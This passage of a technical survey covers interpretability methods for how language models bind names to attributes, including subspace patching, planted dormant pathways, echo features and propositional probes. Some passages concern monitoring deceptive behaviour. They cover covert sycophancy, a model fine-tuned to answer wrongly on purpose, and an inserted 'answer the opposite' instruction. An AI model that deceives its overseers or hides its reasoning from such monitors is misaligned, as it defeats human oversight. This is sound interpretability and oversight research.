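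Their other objections are stronger. The direction in the feed-forward block switched only 4.2% of answers, whereas they usually see about 85% in their own work, so they regard the result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one can matter even if it can't switch the answer on its own. The model normally prefers Mary by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log-odds would lower this to about 6 to 1, which is a noticeable effect.

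Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, in which a patch makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one answer, so its success is not evidence of how the model stores locations. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) agree that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

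The two sides hardly disagree about the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names and switched about 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the block, and neither side thinks the block is where GPT-2 tracks which name came first. They dispute whether a hidden pathway is a real part of the model's structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that the block could contain two signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch could disturb only one of them. They consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in nearly every block. They also admit that rotating the hidden units in the toy network makes the misleading direction look like the good one, so their argument assumes that blocks and attention heads are natural units.

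Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument for anyone who wants to know what a model normally does. Even if a dormant pathway is real, a patch that depends on it shows what the model could do in a state it doesn't otherwise reach.

### Controls for subspaces found by optimisation

Training a subspace to produce a desired answer can select a direction that is partly dormant, because the optimiser accepts any direction that works. Taking the difference between two average activations is safer, because a dormant direction has the same value in both sets of activations and cancels out. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors are differences of this kind, so they are less likely than trained subspaces to include a dormant part.

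Causal interventions aren't completely reliable. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated Feng and Steinhardt's method and found that the edited activations differed from any that the model normally produces. This is hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the original conclusions wrong. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a normally inactive pathway.

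In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches work for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. A typical planted unit responds only when its input exceeds the highest value any test prompt produces, so it never affects normal behaviour. They could tell exactly which patches had depended on the planted units by switching those units off.

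The optimiser found the planted pathways readily. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from pathways of the more visible kinds. When Liu and Chen excluded the subspace that carried the information from the search, the optimiser still found successful patches, which worked mostly through planted pathways. This exclusion is a useful control, because a method's successes aren't good evidence if it also succeeds where it should fail. Comparing with random vectors isn't enough, because a random direction will seldom activate a dormant pathway.

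Nor does it help to check whether the edited activation looks normal. An obvious measure is its distance from the nearest natural activation, but in the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than those that worked properly. A test further along in the model did better. Liu and Chen reran each patch while holding every later feed-forward neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared:

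$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{typical size of } D}$$

Here $D$ is the difference in score between the two possible answers after the patch, and $D_{\text{held}}$ is the same difference with the neurons held in range. If the patch works by normal means, holding the neurons in range should change little. When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, this test ranked a misleading success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it did so 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the test helped in some of these cases but not all.

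The problem may be uncommon in practice, at least in the form this test can detect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% did in a grammar task when the search excluded the subspace that carried the information.

The simplest precautions come from the original dispute, in which both sides favour testing a direction on examples that weren't used to find it. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given token goes through it, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. These precautions matter most for trained subspaces, like the one in which Steele and colleagues separated reality from paintings and beliefs. The best evidence that this subspace isn't an artefact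 is that it also worked for kinds of context that weren't used to train it.

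## Can existing tools read binding information?

Most tools for reading a model's internal states, including probes and sparse autoencoders, look at one activation at a time, so they might miss or misread a binding vector. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas gave reasons for pessimism about these tools. They call their arguments conjectural and often use idealized settings, but later experiments provide evidence about several of the arguments.

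### Labels that form no clusters

Probes and dictionaries find a concept because the activations that contain it have something in common, but binding labels need not share anything from one passage to the next. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the only structure Feng and Steinhardt noted in the binding subspace is distance.

An extreme case shows what this would do to a probe. Let the binding subspace be a plane, and suppose the model picks a new random angle $\theta$ for every passage. Alice and her country get the label $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, while Bob and his country get the opposite one, $(-\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$. Over many passages, the label on "France" is equally likely to point in any direction, whether Alice or Bob lives there. No probe that sees only this label can do better than chance at naming the resident, however much data it has. But the dot product of France's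 label with Alice's is

$$\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$$

if she lives there and −1 if she doesn't. The pairing is easy to read from the two vectors together and impossible to read from either one alone.

Wattenberg and Viégas call information that standard methods systematically miss "dark matter". (Engels and colleagues later used the term for whatever an autoencoder fails to reproduce, which is a broader category.)

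The models researchers have studied are easier to read than this because they give the second pair roughly the same label in every passage, so a dictionary could have an entry for "second pair". Someone who saw this entry active at "France" would still have to find the name with the same label to learn who lives there.

### Echo features

A dictionary might also find the same concept more than once. Suppose a model has to store an ordered pair of vectors, such as one for the current word and one for the previous word. Adding $x$ and $y$ would lose the order, so the model first transforms $y$ with a fixed matrix $A$:

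$$z = x + Ay$$

Let there be $m$ concepts with directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and let $x$ and $y$ each be a sum of a few of them, chosen independently. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are 1 when concept $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, then

$$z = \sum_i a_i v_i + \sum_i b_i (A v_i)$$

If $A$ is random, the vectors $Av_i$ are nearly perpendicular to the vectors $v_i$. So $z$ is a sparse sum of $2m$ nearly perpendicular vectors, the kind of structure dictionary learning is designed to recover. It will return both $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and $Av_1, \dots, Av_m$. Each concept then has two entries, one for the current word and one for the previous word, and nothing in the dictionary connects them. Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies echo features. For a list of three words, each concept would have three entries.

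Smolensky's method of multiplying vectors together could be harder for dictionary learning to handle, because it gives each pair of concepts its own direction. Many pairs would be too rare for a dictionary to learn, and Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring architecture" might be one of them.

Features similar to echo features occur in real models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later says "Aunt Mary". The model has one dictionary entry for "Mary" and another for "the token after 'Mary'". Some of its attention heads match the "Mary" entry at the end of the text with the "token after 'Mary'" entry at the earlier "Sue". An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a looser match between "gleam" and "dream". One entry responds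 to the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the other to a line break after that sound. In both cases the two entries concern the same word or sound, but the model needs both to distinguish, for example, "this word is Mary" from "the last word was Mary".

It is less clear that one matrix connects all the copies. Wattenberg and Viégas say that finding a single linear transformation that pairs up many entries would be strong evidence for their hypothesis. The slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found partly fit this hypothesis, since the same trait has different directions for the current and the previous character. But the traits' similarities to one another differ between the two slots, which suggests something more complicated than a single rotation, though noise may explain part of the difference.

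Zhang and McCoy looked for this kind of shared structure in sentences from a fixed template, such as "the actor will see the chef". They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders and checked for entries that encode a word in a role, such as "actor as subject". They scored each entry by the probability that it is more active when its word-role pair is present than when it is absent, so a useless entry scores 50%. The average score was 94% to 98% in three language models, and 73% to 93% in three models that produce one vector per text. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can therefore learn separate entries for the same word as subject and as object.

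They then calculated a dictionary instead of training one, combining one vector for each word with one for each role. This dictionary scored between 95% and almost 100%, and it reproduced 92% to 99% of the variance in the activations. The entries for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a component, which would not be visible in a plain list of entries.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue on similar grounds that language models don't store every word-and-role pair separately. They approximated the activations of seven language models with combinations of word and role vectors. The approximation also worked for word-role pairs left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as a subject when the word appeared only in other roles in the fitted sentences. They then edited the representation of "the clever doctor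 helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

These results are encouraging for organizing a dictionary, but they are less direct evidence about binding, because "subject" means the same thing in every sentence. A more direct test would train a dictionary on passages that pair the same names and countries in different ways, then check whether any entries show which name goes with which country.

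### Vectors that predict and vectors that control

If a concept has several directions, the best one for predicting a model's behaviour may not be the best one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with toxic language. Imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Let $v$ be the direction for "this word is toxic", so that $Av$ means "the previous word was toxic". Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless function word. Only the component along $Av$ varies there, so the probe learns to compute $\langle x, Av\rangle$. This probe may be very good at predicting whether the model is about to write something toxic.

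The obvious way to prevent this is to subtract $Av$ from the activations. But later layers might pay more attention to whether the current word is toxic. To put numbers on this, suppose that the toxicity of the next word depends on

$$3\langle x, v\rangle + \langle x, Av\rangle$$

and that $v$ and $Av$ are perpendicular and of length one. Moving the activation one unit against $Av$ lowers this quantity by 1. Moving it one unit against $v$ lowers it by 3, and the best possible move of that length, against $3v + Av$, lowers it by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The probe has found a direction with less than a third of the effect that the researcher could have had. A probe trained on tokens from the whole text might have found $v + Av$ instead, which would lower the quantity by 2.8. The choice of training tokens, which may have seemed unimportant, determines how well the intervention works.

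Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vectors for prediction and control differed. They also admit a more ordinary explanation, which is that a probe can pick up any property that correlates with the one of interest. Their example makes echo features a plausible cause of the difference but doesn't show that they are the actual cause.

The slot experiments come closer to a test, because a probe could read the previous character's trait at words where changing it affected only some of the model's answers. Bogdan and Lindsey add in a footnote that steering the prior-entity slot also made no difference when the model had to recite the whole list of characters. So at least one real model has a gap between prediction and control, but the size of the gap depends on the task, and no fixed pair of weights like the 3 and 1 above would describe it.

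### Dictionary labels that name the wrong entity

A large dictionary has too many entries for people to interpret by hand. A common shortcut is to collect the passages where an entry is most active and have a language model describe what they have in common. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that this could mislabel entries that describe a previous entity, because the labelling model relies on the text immediately around the activation.

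An entry that means "the previous character is patient" is most active in sentences about the next character, so the labelling model is given descriptions of Bob when the entry is about Alice. If neighbouring characters have unrelated traits, the descriptions of Bob will have nothing in common and the entry will look meaningless. But if a hasty character often follows a patient one in the texts, the model might label the entry "hasty", which is the opposite of what it encodes. This label would predict the entry's activity fairly well on similar stories. A researcher would need texts in which the two characters' traits vary independently to expose the mistake.

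Bogdan and Lindsey did not measure how often this happens. It could matter for their proposal to detect covert sycophancy by checking whether the user's opinion is active while the model claims to reason independently. A reader could mistake the user's view for the model's own.

### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a tool that avoids many of these problems because it doesn't need one vector to contain the whole answer. The tool finds the names and attributes in a text separately, then uses the binding subspace to join them. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." it should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

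The first part of the tool is a set of ordinary probes for 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. Feng and colleagues averaged the activations for each word and subtracted the mean for its category, which left one vector per word. Each category's probe takes the activation at a token and returns the word whose vector has the highest dot product with it, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold. The tool needs only these 131 word vectors and one binding subspace to cover the $60 \times (16+41+14) = 4{,}260$ possible facts that link a name to a country, food or occupation.

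The subspace is harder to find. The averaging method from Feng and Steinhardt's first paper gives the difference between two names' labels and the difference between two countries' labels, but it doesn't show how a name's label corresponds to a country's. The new method starts with a text about where two people live. It moves the two names' labels to their midpoint and the two countries' labels to theirs. The labels then no longer distinguish the two people or the two countries, so the model gives the right country a probability of about 0.5. Next, the method adds a vector $x$ to the first person's name and subtracts it from the second person's, and does the same to the countries with a vector $y$. $F(x,y)$ is the resulting probability of the right country, averaged over both people and 20 texts.

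Separating only the names doesn't help, because the countries still have identical labels. Separating only the countries doesn't help either. In one dimension, $F$ therefore looks something like this for small changes:

$$F(x,y) \approx 0.5 + hxy$$

If $h$ is positive, $F$ rises when $x$ and $y$ have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. Near the starting point, changing $x$ or $y$ alone has no effect, so the first derivatives are zero whatever the value of $h$. The mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 F/\partial x\,\partial y$, gives $h$. In the full space, each pair of coordinates has one such number. These numbers form a matrix $H$, which is part of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives.

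A singular value decomposition, $H = USV^\top$, splits $H$ into matched pairs of directions, one for names and one for attributes, and ranks them by strength. Feng and colleagues kept the top 50 directions out of 5,120. They score how strongly two tokens $s$ and $t$ are bound by

$$d(s,t) = Z_s^\top\, U_{50}\, S_{50}^2\, U_{50}^\top\, Z_t$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the activations at layer 15. They use the name directions for both tokens because they believe that the labels on a name and its attribute are still the same at this layer and diverge later.

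Fitting a subspace to examples with known pairings is a more obvious approach, but it might capture only the labels in those examples. Distributed alignment search, trained on texts about two people, found a subspace that could be used to exchange the first and second labels but not the second and third. The Hessian method also used only texts about two people, yet its directions worked for all three exchanges.

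The last step is a lookup. In the example, the name probe responds at "Greg" and "Laura", and the occupation probe at "nurse" and "physicist". The tool then scores every occupation against every name. With invented scores, the result might be:

| | Greg | Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Physicist | 0.2 | 0.7 |

It assigns each occupation to the name with the highest score, so Greg is the nurse and Laura is the physicist. The relation "works as" comes from the word's category, because each category has only one relation.

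### Reading a model that answers wrongly

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six facts in all. They trained the probes on sentences from a simple template. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the test texts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they also asked the model itself about each fact.

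They report how often all six facts were right, and an overlap score (the Jaccard index), which is the number of correct facts divided by the number of distinct facts across the tool's list and the true list. One wrong pairing out of six gives an overlap of $5/7 \approx 0.71$, and three wrong give $3/9 \approx 0.33$. A tool that recognized every word but guessed the pairings would score roughly 0.33, and a version with a random subspace did too.

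| Text | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Template, "opposite" instruction | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
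| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

On ordinary texts, asking the model works at least as well. Much of the probes' difficulty with Spanish is in recognizing words. The food probe identified the right foods in 58% of the Spanish stories, compared with 74% for occupations, 88% for countries and 92% for names. If these errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 35% of the stories. The complete tool was right in 26%, so pairing the words added relatively few errors.

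The probes are more useful when the model's answers are unreliable. In one setting, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", as if an attacker had inserted it. The model's answers became much worse, but the probes' results hardly changed. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, declaring an "opposite day" reversed a probe for factual answers. This is probably because their probe read the activation at the answer, where the model was already following the instruction, whereas propositional probes read the activations at the words of the passage. The attack is mild, though, since "nurse" has no clear opposite and a model that obeys such an instruction isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

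In another setting, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. None of its answers were right, but the probes' overlap score was 0.68, about twice the score expected from guessing. The probes recovered all six facts in only 9% of the texts, down from 26% before the fine-tuning, so the training had also disturbed the activations that the probes read.

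The third setting was gender bias. The texts stated each of two people's gender and occupation, and the researchers asked the model for the gender of the person with a given occupation. They also used probes to check whether the occupation was more strongly bound to the word for male or for female. Both methods were more accurate when the text agreed with stereotypes, but the probes were much less biased. Feng and colleagues infer that stereotypes influence how the model binds words as well as how it answers. Probes can avoid errors that arise when the model answers, but they will still reproduce errors in the binding.

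### A closed world with two people

The tool covers only 131 words and three relations. It determines the relation from the kind of word, so it couldn't distinguish living in Italy from being born there.

In texts about three people, the scores also did not clearly separate the second person's attributes from the third's, even though exchanging labels in the same subspace worked. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 directions carry unrelated information, which would add noise to every comparison but wouldn't stop an exchange from working. Longer lists would add another problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also rely on signals tied to particular words in such lists, and a subspace for labels might not include those signals.

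The scores also depend partly on order. One set of texts introduced Alice and Bob together, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The tool got both countries right in 44% of these texts, while random guessing would get 25% and always matching the first name with the first country would get none. So the subspace seems to contain both the true pairing and some information about order. In 78% of its failures, the tool assigned both countries to the same person, and requiring each person to have a different country raised its accuracy to 76%. Inserting long descriptions between a name and its country did not make the tool less accurate.

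### Reading the comparisons that attention makes

Attention heads already compare pairs of tokens, so another approach is to read binding from their queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues write the activations at both tokens as sums of dictionary entries and multiply them out. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of entries $v_i$ and $v_j$ at the two tokens, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the attention score is

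$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, v_i^\top W v_j + \text{terms for the bias and the dictionary's error}$$

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of entries. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' features, lists the pairs that contribute most to attention in Qwen3-1.7B.

One of their examples resembles binding. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. The heads that select the letter attend to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there, and the researchers confirmed the feature's role by weakening it at that option and adding it to wrong ones. However, this feature has an ordinary meaning. If a head matches labels that have no dictionary entries, the match ends up in the error terms, and the researcher sees a high score with no explanation. Kamath and colleagues also note that their method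 doesn't automatically show why a head did not attend to other tokens. An explanation of binding needs this information too, because a label is useful only if the competing labels are different.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* tests binding directly and needs no dictionary. The texts put nine items in nine boxes and ask where one of them is. To isolate order, the method multiplies each query $q$ by the keys $k$ of the boxes and compares two averages:

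$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{same place in the order}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{different place}]$$

Whatever doesn't depend on the match cancels out. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's queries and keys, and the item's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping two boxes' keys within either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping them within both moved most of it, while swaps within random subspaces had a negligible effect. The method left part of the attention score unexplained, and researchers have to know what kind of match to look for.

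This method would work even in the extreme case of random angles. Suppose a head uses the labels directly as queries and keys. Averaging the labels gives zero, but averaging the products gives $\tfrac{1}{2}I$ for matching pairs and $-\tfrac{1}{2}I$ for the others, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The difference is $I$, so the method recovers both dimensions of the binding subspace. Labels that form no clusters are therefore a problem for tools that read single vectors, but not for this method.

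### Comparing tokens

Earlier work on BERT had already found information in the relations between tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a result about grammar, in which a fixed matrix $M$ makes the squared distance between two words' vectors match the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree:

$$\|M t_i - M t_j\|^2 \approx \text{number of links}$$

In "Alice draws green squares", "green" links to "squares" and "squares" links to "draws". If each link contributes a vector of length one, perpendicular to the others, the squared distance from "green" to "draws" is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$.

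They suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens' vectors, which might reveal entries for relations. This could work for grammar, where the direction of a difference may indicate the type of link. It may not work for binding labels. With random angles, the labels of a matching pair differ by zero, and those of any other pair differ by a vector of length 2 in a random direction. Only the length of the difference is then informative, but dictionaries are trained to capture recurring directions.

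Someone who wants to know what a model has recorded about France therefore needs to check which concepts are active at "France", which name's label is closest to the label there, and how far away the next closest is. A language model trained to describe activations in words also needs to compare labels. If a label is all that connects "France" to Alice, training cannot teach the describing model to name her from the activation at "France" alone.

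The choice of layer also matters, since Tulu-2-13b seems to read a name's label around layer 15 and an attribute's around layer 30. Comparing every pair of tokens would take a lot of computation, because a 1,000-token text has 499,500 pairs. Propositional probes reduce this by comparing only the tokens where a word probe has detected something, which works as long as the probes cover the relevant words.
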